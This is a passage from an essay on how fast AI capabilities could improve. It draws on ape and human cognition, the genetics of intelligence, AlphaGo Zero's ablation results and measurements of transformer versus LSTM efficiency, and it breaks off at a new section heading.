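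Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, reject the comparison altogether. They liken it to early American intelligence tests, whose designers mistook immigrants' unfamiliarity with English for a lack of ability. The children came from homes where people routinely point at things, while the apes lived in institutions and took the tests behind mesh. Every ape was also older than every child. In an earlier experiment by Michael Tomasello, one of Herrmann's co-authors, the apes as a group were worse than children at using pointing to find hidden objects, but the two apes raised among people did about as well as the children.

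Herrmann and colleagues had anticipated some of these objections. The sanctuary apes had close contact with people and were bolder around new people and objects than the children were. But this can't rule out subtler effects of upbringing. In *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars*, Kalan and Tennie (2026) point out that many captive apes lost their mothers early, which may harm their social abilities, while contact with humans tends to improve them. It's hard to know which effect is larger in any particular group.

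Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tests to 18 macaques and baboons, which scored largely the same as the apes. A baboon has fewer than half as many neurons as a chimpanzee. Either the ape's extra neurons add little cognitive ability, or the tests are too crude to detect the difference. If the tests are that crude, equal scores for toddlers and chimpanzees are weak evidence that the two reason equally well.

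### Better learners or more to learn?

Humans might owe most of their power to culture, since nobody works out how to smelt iron or do algebra alone. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that culture can explain the sudden rise of humans even if their brains didn't suddenly improve. Other animals learn throughout their lives, but most of what they learn is lost when they die, while humans began to pass on a useful fraction of what they learned.

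Pope roughly estimates how much difference this made. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution updates the species once. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn enters the culture, culture still moves about 100,000 times faster than evolution. The exact figure means little, because an update to a brain and a change to a gene pool differ in kind, but the gap is so large that the argument holds even if the estimate is far off.

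Pope says AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate, because they already spend most of their computation on training a single large model and don't throw away billions of steps of learning for each small design change. He also thinks humans became good at so many things because science and culture kept widening what they could learn from, not because of a small change to the brain's architecture. He still thinks AI could improve quickly, for example if AI systems do AI research, but he doesn't think human evolution is evidence that it will.

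Archaeology gives some support to the view that much of human progress came from culture. People in Central Europe were carving sequences of signs more than 40,000 years ago. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* (2026) compares these with protocuneiform, the accounting marks that preceded writing in Mesopotamia over 5,000 years ago. The carved sequences had roughly the same capacity for information as the earliest protocuneiform. If people already had the intelligence needed for protocuneiform, going from hunting camps to cities required no further improvement in the brain.

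But culture is only useful to a brain that can absorb it. The best evidence comes from apes that grew up with human language around them. Kanzi, a bonobo, learned to communicate by pointing at symbols. When he was eight, Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues gave him 660 spoken requests, such as to put one object into another. He carried out 72% correctly, compared with 66% for a two-year-old girl. Children master full grammar within a few years of that age, but Kanzi, who lived to 44, never got beyond short strings of symbols. He did far better than critics of ape research had expected, but learned much less than a child does from a similar environment.

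Children can even create a language when nobody supplies one. Deaf children in Nicaragua had no shared language when new schools brought them together around 1980. They developed a sign language, and each new group of young pupils made its grammar richer. This suggests humans have an improved ability to learn and use language, though it doesn't show they reason better about everything else.

A small improvement in learning could also have had a large effect through culture. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the first mistake comes on average at the tenth copy. At 95% it comes at the twentieth, and at 99% at the hundredth. People have more time to improve skills that last longer. But some skills are easier to copy than others, so the number of skills a group could keep may have grown gradually, even if each skill required its own threshold of copying accuracy.

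Yudkowsky accepts that learning to accumulate knowledge may have been a one-time gain for a species, but he doubts that humans have achieved all of it. People still have to teach each skill slowly, through words and practice, whereas AI systems could copy whole skills to one another. Yet a group might gain more by going from keeping nothing to keeping 1% of what it learns than by going from 1% to 99%. He finds it much less plausible that humans have reached the limit of general understanding, since many people try to learn linear algebra and fail.

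### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano instead argues that natural selection did not favor scientific ability for its own sake. In a passage that Richard Ngo quotes in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, he says that simple changes might well have given chimpanzees far more talent for technology, science or culture. But a chimpanzee that is slightly better at teaching has few extra offspring as a result, even if its species would benefit in the long run. Once our ancestors' way of life made such talents an advantage, selection could improve them quickly. AI companies, by contrast, always select for usefulness, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise more smoothly.

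This fits the history of technology, where AI Impacts found large jumps far more often in side features than in how well a technology did its main job. It also explains why brains could go so long without improving in ways that later proved important. Christiano has suggested that a mind only as smart as a crow, but designed for science and engineering, might outdo humans at both.

Ngo gives even odds that chimpanzees were one simple change away from culture. Perhaps evolution didn't select for cultural skills because language benefits one animal only if others can use it too, and because listeners can't be sure that speakers are honest. But altruism faces similar obstacles and has evolved many times, often beginning among relatives. Cultural skills might instead be of little use, or too complex to evolve, until a species is already clever in other ways. In that case, even a search aimed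 directly at culture would have produced a sudden jump.

Ngo is less confident that AI researchers will always pursue every simple and powerful idea, and gives that a 30% chance. Many researchers gave up on neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969) set out the limits of simple networks. An idea overlooked for years may also have a larger effect when someone finally tries it, because computers will be much more powerful by then. Still, Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting very fast progress, and he describes all these numbers as rough.

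The essay *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* adds that evolution takes small steps, so any fast rise in ability must mean some small steps bring large gains. It also questions whether AI companies select for intelligence any more directly than evolution did, since they mostly measure narrower things such as test scores. A reader replied that evolution began selecting strongly for intelligence only late, and may have made fast but steady progress after that.

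Christiano's reply weakens the case for a sudden jump in AI, but it doesn't suggest that improvements are hard to find. If he is right, simple changes that would greatly improve some abilities had been available for a long time, and evolution found them soon after they began to improve fitness. This is compatible with low recalcitrance, at least between the ape brain and the human one. It is still unclear whether AI developers have neglected any ability as badly as evolution neglected the ability to do science.

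### Differences among living people

People differ a great deal in how well they reason, though their brains share the same general plan. If one simple change could make a human brain much better, some people might already have it. Geneticists have looked for such changes and have instead found thousands of variants with tiny effects.

The largest genetic studies use years of schooling as a proxy for intelligence, because it is easy to record, though it also reflects personality, family and opportunity. James Lee and colleagues (2018) compared the DNA of 1.1 million people and found 1,271 variants linked to schooling. A typical variant was associated with less than two extra weeks of school. Aysu Okbay and colleagues (2022) studied three million people and found nearly 4,000 variants. Rare mutations can severely damage intelligence, but no common variant is known to raise it by much.

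Many genetic variants with tiny effects can still add up to large differences in IQ. Suppose that 10,000 variants affect IQ, each with a better and a worse version that are equally common. Everyone carries two copies of each variant, so the average person has 10,000 better copies out of 20,000. If each better copy adds 0.15 points, chance differences in the number of better copies produce a standard deviation of about 10.6 points, which would account for half the variance in IQ scores.

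If the effects kept adding up, someone with all 20,000 better copies would score 1,500 points above average. A score that high would be meaningless, and the effects would surely stop adding up long before then. But the sum shows why the physicist Stephen Hsu expects that people could be far more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived. There may be a lot of room for improvement even if each change helps only a little.

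Brain size explains only a little of the differences in human intelligence. Yudkowsky puts its correlation with IQ at about 0.3 and warns that childhood nutrition or disease could affect both. Gideon Nave and colleagues (2019) found a correlation of 0.19 with reasoning scores in more than 13,000 British volunteers. At these correlations, someone whose brain is one standard deviation (roughly 10%) larger than average would score about 3 to 4.5 points higher. John von Neumann's brain was not twice the normal size, so his exceptional ability must have come mostly from something else. That could have been better wiring, which at least suggests that brains of about the same size can differ in quality.

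But differences among living people may be the wrong place to look for large improvements. Suppose a new mutation gives its carriers 1% more offspring, in a population of 10,000. If it survives the first few generations, it will typically reach everyone in about 2,000 generations, or 50,000 years. After that, it no longer causes differences between people. The differences that remain come mostly from variants that are too weak, too new or too harmful in other ways for selection to have spread them to everyone.

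### Why evolution hasn't done it already

Bostrom and his colleague Anders Sandberg turned this into a general test for proposals to improve the human body or brain, which they call the evolutionary optimality challenge. In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), they ask why, if a change would be an improvement, people haven't already evolved to have it. A drug or gene that appears to make everyone cleverer with no drawbacks should arouse suspicion, because evolution has had a long time to produce the same effect.

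One of three possible answers is that the old drawbacks may no longer matter. A brain that needed 20% more energy could have been fatal in a famine, but most people today could supply that energy by eating an extra sandwich. Surgeons can also deliver babies whose heads are too large for the birth canal.

Evolution selects only for offspring, and greater intelligence may not lead to more of them. Yudkowsky mentions that von Neumann had one child. He also notes that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people do now, and infers that there has been no strong pressure towards larger brains in recent times. Intelligence could have kept improving with brain size long after those improvements stopped leading to more offspring.

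Or the improvement may be out of evolution's reach. Each step has to survive selection, so evolution can't make a brain worse for a thousand generations to reach a better design. The appendix may be an example. A slightly smaller one might get infected more easily, which would keep selection from eliminating it even if people would be better off without one.

All three answers apply to machines. The size of a data centre isn't limited by a birth canal, its owners can buy more electricity, and engineers can discard a whole design and start again. So although the challenge is a good reason to doubt that a small adjustment would make human neurons much more effective, it is a poor reason to doubt that better designs exist. It also doesn't show that AI architectures are hard to improve, because evolution hasn't worked on them and people have been improving them for decades. Whether the cortex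 already uses a learning method that would improve AI is a separate question.

### Answers to the four questions

**Did ability rise while knowledge and computation stayed the same?** Nobody can say, because knowledge and computation also rose. Kanzi's case suggests that humans learn more from similar experience, which is part of what basic intelligence means. But a child also has about twice as many cortical neurons as an ape, which might explain the difference. A fair test would need an ape brain with human wiring, or a human brain with an ape's number of neurons.

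The gain in ability from apes to humans was enormous if we count everything humans can now do, from music to particle physics. The part due to individual brains is much smaller, and nobody has a unit for measuring it. Toddlers are well ahead of apes at learning from others and probably somewhat ahead at reasoning about hidden causes. These abilities are general in effect because they let a person acquire almost any other skill.

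**How simple was the change?** The known genetic changes that affected brain growth are simple, and some involve only a few letters of DNA. But the human and chimpanzee genomes differ at about 35 million letters, roughly half of which changed on the human side. Most of these changes probably do nothing. The number that matter for intelligence could be a few dozen or many thousands. Until that is known, human evolution supports neither the view that intelligence has a simple core nor the view that it comes from many small improvements.

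**How much search did it take?** Six million years is 240,000 generations of 25 years each. If between 10,000 and 100,000 of our ancestors were alive at any time, between 2.4 and 24 billion of them lived in that period, and each one was a trial that lasted a lifetime. No AI company could afford billions of full training runs. But mutations are random and aren't guided by why earlier ones failed, so a researcher with some understanding should need far fewer trials.

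*Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* lists elephants, whales, capuchin monkeys and some birds as animals that separately evolved abilities much like those of apes, with very different brains. Human-level intelligence has appeared only once. The step to it from ape-like intelligence may have been a likely one that our ancestors happened to take first, or it may have been very unlikely. We would see the same history either way, because only a species that has taken the step can ask how hard it was.

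## AlphaGo Zero: a simpler program that learned without human games

Nobody can rewire an ape's brain like a human's while keeping the number of neurons the same, but programmers can run that kind of test on software. The Go program AlphaGo Zero, which Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced in October 2017, is a good early case. Others have since reached the same strength with much less computation, but DeepMind tested several of the program's parts separately, so we can say a fair amount about where its ability came from.

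In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. A game can last 300 moves, most with hundreds of options, so no computer can search to the end. Earlier versions of AlphaGo dealt with this by combining two neural networks. One proposed moves, and DeepMind first trained it to imitate human experts. The other estimated who was winning. These versions also used "rollouts", which are fast, rough games played out to the end, and hand-designed features of the board. AlphaGo Zero used only one network and no human games, rollouts or hand-designed features. It started with the rules, the shape of the board and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing.

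### How it learned

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a loop that repeats millions of times:

1. The network takes in a board position. It gives every legal move a probability and estimates who will win.
2. A tree search looks ahead 1,600 times from that position, using the network to decide which lines to follow and to judge the positions they lead to.
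3. The program plays one of the moves the search tried most often, then does the same for the other side until the game ends.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move closer to the search's choices, and its estimates closer to the actual winner.

At each step down the tree, the search takes the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* × *P* × √(total tries) / (1 + tries of this move)

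*Q* is the average result so far of the lines that begin with the move, *P* is the network's probability for it, and *c* is a constant. The second part is a bonus for promising moves that the search has rarely tried.

Suppose there are two legal moves, and the network gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%. The search has tried the first move 90 times, with an average result of 0.50, and the second 10 times, with an average of 0.45 (1 is a certain win and −1 a certain loss). If *c* is 1, the first move scores about 0.59 and the second 0.63, so the search tries the second again. If that move keeps turning out well, the 1,600 tries might end up split 600 to 1,000. Training then pushes the network's probabilities from 80% and 20% towards 37.5% and 62.5%. The next search starts from a better guess and can find even better moves.

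The tree search supplies a better choice to learn from at every move, according to the introduction to *Eric Jang*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview with a roboticist who rebuilt AlphaGo. This avoids a common problem in learning by trial and error, where you can't tell from a win after 200 moves which of them were good.

### Where the strength came from

DeepMind compared the versions on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. TPUs are Google's own AI chips.

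| Program | Human games in training | Chips used in play | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (October 2015) | Yes | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (March 2016) | Yes | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | Yes | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) | No | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network, no search | No | Not given | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol, trained for months. AlphaGo Zero overtook it after 36 hours of training and beat it 100 games to 0 after 72 hours. A second AlphaGo Zero, with a larger network and 40 days of training, beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11.

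Learning without human games, which made the headlines, probably accounts for the smaller part of AlphaGo Zero's improvement over AlphaGo Lee. AlphaGo Master used the same learning algorithm and the same kind of network as AlphaGo Zero but kept the human games, hand-designed features and rollouts, and it was already 1,119 Elo points ahead of AlphaGo Lee. AlphaGo Zero dropped all three and was another 327 points ahead. So about three-quarters of the improvement came while DeepMind was still using human knowledge.

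Learning only from human games produced a weaker player. DeepMind trained a network with the same architecture to predict the moves in a large collection of human games. This network remained better than AlphaGo Zero's at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training.

Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, credit the new algorithm above the other changes, but the design of the network also mattered a great deal. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same set of self-play games and gave each the same search and five seconds a move. Replacing the old network with a residual one added over 600 Elo; a 600-point lead means winning about 97% of games. (In a residual network, each block of layers adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it, which makes very deep networks easier to train.) Merging the two networks into one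 added about another 600, partly because it saved computation but mostly because one set of internal features had to serve both purposes.

This is close to the ablation we'd want, since the training games and the thinking time were fixed. But the residual network was also deeper, so it took more computation to train. And all four networks learned from games that the finished AlphaGo Zero had played, so the test doesn't measure how much the learning loop contributed.

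The loop also needed an enormous amount of computation. The table lists only the four TPUs the program used to play once it was trained. In the three-day training run, it played 4.9 million games against itself, at about 0.4 seconds a move. If a game lasts 200 moves, one machine would have taken about 12 years to play them all, so DeepMind would have needed roughly 1,500 machines to finish in three days.

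Search during play was worth 2,130 Elo points. If the Elo scale holds over so large a gap, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Yet the network alone, which played its first choice without looking ahead, was nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which had beaten the European champion using search on 176 GPUs. Training had taught the network to pick immediately many good moves that would otherwise have required search. More search still helped after training, and in *ELF OpenGo* (2019), a reimplementation by Facebook, doubling it added about 200 Elo to the final model.

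### Chess and shogi

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied AlphaZero, a slightly more general version of AlphaGo Zero, to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). They used the same network design and settings for all three, except that they scaled the amount of random exploration to the number of legal moves. They trained a separate copy for each game, with 5,000 TPUs to generate the self-play games.

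| Game | Opponent | AlphaZero's wins | Draws | Losses | Training time to pass a strong program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 | 4 hours |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 | Under 2 hours |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero (3-day version) | 60 | 0 | 40 | 8 hours (AlphaGo Lee) |

AlphaZero beat Stockfish at chess while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, almost 900 times fewer. Its better judgment of positions outweighed Stockfish's speed. But AlphaZero's neural network did far more arithmetic per position, and the two programs ran on very different hardware, so the match doesn't establish which method used computation better.

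The transfer shows that the learning method was general across board games, although it relied on perfect knowledge of the rules and a clear winner. The skills it produced were specific to each game, so the chess copy couldn't play shogi. Even within one game, the skill had gaps. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs trained to exploit KataGo, a later Go program of the same kind. They beat it by leading it into blunders, even though they weren't good at Go.

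### What more computation bought

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones 2021) used AlphaZero's method to measure how much training can substitute for search, and vice versa. Jones trained about 200 networks on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. A program trained with ten times as much computation could play equally well with about one-fifteenth as much computation during play. A developer who expects a program to play many games can therefore save computation overall by training it longer and letting it search less.

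In Hex, each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo, until play was perfect. At that rate, a change worth 600 Elo has a compute-equivalent gain of about 16, although the rate may differ in Go. Jones had wondered whether strength would leap at some point, as if the program had found a key insight, but it improved smoothly. He warned that this might be peculiar to Hex, but it suggests that even a method far better than its predecessors can improve steadily as it is scaled up.

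In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that ten times the computation improved AlphaGo Zero by 2 to 4 standard deviations of skill among human Go players. The best person in a field of two million is about five standard deviations above the median. Greenblatt based his estimate on a training curve. Between hours 15 and 40, the program went from about the level of the thousandth-best human to somewhat above the best, a gain of perhaps 1.9 standard deviations for a bit less than three times the computation.

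That would imply a return of about 4 per tenfold increase, but he discounts it for two reasons. Progress within a single training run can look misleadingly fast, and the larger AlphaGo Zero seems to have needed more computation to cover the same range. Without search during play, he thinks the return might be closer to 1. He expects about 1.2 for AI systems that already match top human professionals, so even by his estimate Go was unusually favourable.

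DeepMind's original design also left a lot of room for improvement. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu 2019) combined several smaller improvements in KataGo and cut the computation needed by a factor of 50. KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo after training for 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, while ELF OpenGo had trained for two weeks on thousands of GPUs. Much of the saving came from techniques that weren't specific to Go, but according to *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), their usefulness still depends on the game.

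*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) suggests another inefficiency. If a pattern found in Connect Four and a similar small game also holds for Go and chess, DeepMind's networks were up to 100 times too small for the computation it used on them. AlphaGo Zero was a rough first version of a big idea, and a series of smaller ideas then improved its efficiency about as much as another big idea might have.

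### Yudkowsky and Hanson on what it showed

Yudkowsky and Hanson had argued since 2008 about whether one AI system might improve itself rapidly and leave everyone else behind. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* revisits the debate to see whose predictions were better. Hanson thought that knowledge and specialised parts, built up by many companies, would matter much more than the architecture Yudkowsky emphasised.

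In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted the program as evidence for his side. DeepMind had discarded everything people had learned about Go over centuries, and the resulting program was stronger. A single laboratory had built it without relying on a market of suppliers. Go programs had also gone from losing to professionals to far surpassing them in about two years, without any program redesigning itself. He admitted that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that Go is a closed world where a program can generate its own experience. But he replied that people had the same closed world and took centuries to learn what the program learned in three days.

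AlphaGo Zero learned quickly because it played quickly, but its data efficiency was poor compared with a human's. Someone who played five games a day would need about 2,700 years to match the 4.9 million games AlphaGo Zero played in training.

Hanson answered that computer science had always had simple tools that outperform people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists, and that AlphaGo Zero was another. Software that does many different things usually combines such tools in complicated ways, and in his experience its details matter more than its architecture.

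DeepMind's ratings somewhat support Hanson's view that most innovations are small. AlphaGo gained about 120 Elo a month between the Fan and Lee versions, 110 a month from Lee to Master, and 36 a month from Master to Zero. If there was a big jump, it came earlier, when AlphaGo Fan appeared roughly 1,200 points above Crazy Stone, an older program. But Hanson's comparison with sorting overlooks that AlphaGo Zero replaced most of a complicated system with one tool, rather than adding a tool to it, and played better. If that kept happening in broader fields, their complexity would do little to prevent sudden progress.

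Something similar happened with the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, in which a simple, standard architecture and a lot of computation beat many specialised programs. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, commented years later under Yudkowsky's post that much of it also applied to these models. Hanson had wrongly expected AI systems to use Cyc, a hand-built database of common-sense facts, well before they could use ordinary human writing. The idea that a broadly capable system would need many hand-built parts was also wrong.

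But language models also learned from a huge amount of human writing, so accumulated knowledge turned out to matter far more than one would have expected from AlphaGo Zero. Even later models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers generally start from that writing. DeepMind's lead in Go didn't last either, because it published its method and others used it to build superhuman programs within about two years. Yudkowsky was closer to right about how simple the architecture could be, and Hanson was closer about how much the content would matter.

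Nobody yet knows whether learning without human examples can produce general intelligence. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, has founded a company to try this. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that the company is worth $5 billion and aims to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs.

### Answers to the four questions

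At least part of the gain in ability came without added knowledge or computation. AlphaGo Zero started with less knowledge than AlphaGo Lee and used a twelfth as many chips in play. The merged network is the clearest evidence, because it learned from the same games as the separate networks and had the same time per move. It is harder to say how much of the whole advance came from computation in training.

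The gain was very large for Go, and the same method worked for chess and shogi with almost no changes. All three are two-player games with fixed rules, no hidden information and results a computer can score. The improvement is much broader than Kadane's algorithm but much narrower than the difference between apes and humans.

The change was simple once known, and AlphaGo Zero had fewer parts than AlphaGo. Jang says on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a project that once took a DeepMind team and millions of dollars now takes a few thousand dollars of rented computing, with AI writing the code.

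Most of the ideas behind AlphaGo Zero were old. Researchers had described alternating between judging a strategy and improving it by 1960, and tree search for Go by 2006. Residual networks came from image recognition in 2015. In 2014, another group had trained a network to play Atari games using the results of tree search, but never used the trained network to guide the search. Within two years of AlphaGo Fan, DeepMind did both, in a paper with 17 authors: the network guided the search, and the search results trained the network. Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber published much the same method for Hex in 2017. Since two groups found the idea at nearly the same time, it was probably not very hard to find by then, though it depended on decades of other people's work.

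## From recurrent networks to the transformer

The learning method behind AlphaGo Zero worked for three board games, but the transformer works for text, computer code, images and protein sequences with little redesign. Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues published this architecture in 2017, and it replaced an older design, the recurrent network. Researchers have since trained both on the same text and measured how much computation each needs, which makes the transformer the best case so far for asking how much a change of architecture can do.

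Most of these comparisons use a measure called loss. A language model predicts the next word (strictly the next token, which may be part of a word), and its loss is lower when it gives the right word a higher probability. At a loss of 5.3, the model typically gives the right word a probability of about 1 in 200, compared with about 1 in 80 at a loss of 4.4. Loss can't fall to zero, because nobody could predict every next word with certainty.

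### How each network processes a sentence

Suppose a model has to continue "The dogs that Anna saw in the park". To predict "were" rather than "was", it needs to use the plural "dogs" from seven words earlier.

The most successful recurrent network was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997. It goes through the sentence one word at a time and carries a memory, a fixed-length list of numbers. At each word it calculates how much of the old memory to keep and how much new information to add. The information about "dogs" therefore has to survive an update at every word in between. If each update preserves 98% of it, 82% is left after 10 words but only 13% after 100. An LSTM can learn to preserve some things almost perfectly, but its memory is the same size for a sentence as for a book, so it can't keep everything.

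A transformer keeps a separate list of numbers for every word and moves information between words directly, by a calculation called attention. From each word's list, the network computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the current word's query with the key of each earlier word to get a score, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of a word = e<sup>score</sup> / (sum of e<sup>score</sup> over all the words)

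The result is the average of the words' values, using these weights. If the scores for "dogs", "Anna" and "park" are 3, 1 and 0, and we ignore the other words, the weights are 84%, 11% and 4%. Most of the information that reaches the current position then comes from "dogs", and it arrives in one step no matter how far back "dogs" was. A transformer does this many times in parallel in each layer and stacks dozens of layers.

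Attention also makes training much faster. The whole text is available during training, so a transformer can process all its words at once, which suits modern chips, whereas an LSTM has to finish each word before starting the next. But a transformer compares every pair of words, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of comparisons.

### From attention to the transformer

Attention began as an addition to recurrent networks. Early translation networks compressed the whole source sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers and did badly on long sentences. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio let the network look back at the individual source words as it wrote the translation. Two years later, other researchers used attention without recurrence to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Vaswani and his colleagues then built a translation network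 without recurrence.

So the transformer, like AlphaGo Zero, was made partly by removing something from earlier systems, and it came only three years after attention became part of translation networks. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) cites a comparison of English-to-French translation in which a transformer matched a recurrent network from 2014 with 61 times less training compute.

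### Most later changes made little difference

Researchers soon proposed dozens of improvements to the transformer, but hardly anyone adopted them. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) compared more than 40 of these variants, all rebuilt in one codebase and trained the same way, at about 220 million parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns). Most brought no meaningful improvement. Of those that helped, most were minor changes, such as a different formula inside each layer, made the model larger or slower, or came from people who had worked in the same codebase.

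Coding errors could have produced the same result even if the ideas were good. Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and all six who replied said it was correct. Poorly chosen training settings are harder to rule out, because the researchers deliberately used the same settings for every variant. But when they tried 25 configurations of one promising design, 23 still did worse than the ordinary transformer.

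Newer ideas have done little better. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, tested 19 variants at 1.2 billion parameters, using the same text and almost exactly the same computation for each. After correcting for the number of tests, they found two variants clearly better than the standard design and five clearly worse. One of the two better variants then failed to train at 3 billion parameters. The other, a one-line change called Softpick, raised the average score on 12 benchmarks from 48.3% to 49.2%.

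But there may be more small gains than this strict test suggests. All seven promising variants that completed training at 3 billion parameters beat the standard design, by 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points. The largest gain was about what the standard design had gained from becoming two and a half times as large. Zhao and colleagues ran each of these larger models only once, so luck could account for some of the difference.

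### An advantage that grows with computation

Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the computation needed to train a language model to a given loss by a factor of about 22,000 in roughly a decade, which is odd if most changes since 2017 did little. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which ideas were responsible.

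They began with ablations on a transformer of 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Modern component | Gain over the older one |
|---|---|
| Normalisation (keeps the numbers inside the network in range) | 1.87× |
| Optimizer (the rule for adjusting the parameters) | 1.67× |
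| Position encoding (records the order of the words) | 1.44× |
| Activation function (a formula inside each layer) | 1.17× |
| Learning-rate schedule (how the size of the adjustments changes) | Under 1.05× |

Multiplying gains like these exaggerates their combined effect. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once, the efficiency loss was 1.33×, while multiplying the separate losses gave 3.55×. For the whole change from an LSTM to a modern transformer, the product was 21.7× and the measured gain was 7.9×. They attribute the gap to modern components working well together, so that an old component reduces efficiency more in a modern model than it did in its original one. The size of the gap is uncertain, because when they used individual training runs instead of fitted curves, the combined loss for the four components was 2.7×, not far below the predicted 3.55×.

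The next experiment varied the amount of computation. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same collection of web text, and tuned the learning rate for each design. They then fitted the results to a simple law:

loss = 1.9 + *A* / *C*<sup>α</sup>

*C* is training compute, and 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model can avoid. The exponent α determines how quickly the avoidable part of the loss shrinks as compute grows. It was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times as much compute therefore removes 19% of a transformer's avoidable loss but only 14% of an LSTM's.

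The effect of this small difference grows with the amount of computation. If a developer trains a transformer with ten times as much computation, an LSTM needs 10<sup>0.093/0.067</sup>, or about 24 times as much, to match the improvement. The transformer's advantage therefore grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in its computation. On the fitted curves, its compute-equivalent gain is 7.9× at a loss of 5.3 and 29× at a loss of 4.4. Extrapolating the curves to the amounts of computation that developers used in 2017 gives a gain of about 77×.

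The transformer is therefore a scale-dependent improvement, but later changes to it seem not to be. A transformer with four components reverted to their 2017 versions had a slope of 0.089, which Gundlach and colleagues consider close enough to 0.093 to treat the gain from those components as constant across scales. Replacing the optimizer also left the slope almost unchanged.

### Where a 3,360-fold gain came from

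One other change, a better balance between model size and training text, brought gains that grew with computation. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind showed with their Chinchilla model that this rule made models too large and trained them on too little text. With a budget of 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, the old rule implies a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens. The formula that Gundlach and colleagues use for the new rule implies about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. At that budget the new balance improves training efficiency by a factor of 3.7, and the gain is greater at larger budgets.

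Gundlach and colleagues then estimated the total gain over an LSTM at the 2023 budget. Gains multiply, so they used logarithms to work out each one's share of the total.

| Change | Gain | Logarithm (base 10) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, sized by the old rule | 352× | 2.55 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7× | 0.57 | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6× | 0.41 | 12% |
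| Total | about 3,360× | 3.53 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes together account for 88% of the logarithmic gain. This strongly supports the view that a few large ideas matter more than many small ones, but the figures in the table are extrapolations, not measurements. The experiments used at most about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for the 2023 models. The 3.7× figure comes from a formula, and the last line includes a 2× gain that Gundlach and colleagues took from other research.

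The total is also very sensitive to the slopes. If the gap between them were 25% smaller or larger, with the curves held in place at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, the total would be 485× or 35,860×. The two large changes would still account for most of it. A bigger worry is that researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better settings might make the LSTM's slope steeper. But the training texts were only 128 tokens long, which probably understates the transformer's advantage, since direct access to earlier words is more useful in long texts.

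If the result is roughly right, a steady rate of progress is weak evidence of how often anyone has a new idea. If a company kept the same transformer design and trained it with about four times as much computation each year, its methods would appear to improve by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with the previous year's transformer. Some models of a software intelligence explosion may therefore overestimate what AI researchers could achieve with a fixed amount of hardware, because they use such rates to predict it.

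### Why another estimate is much smaller

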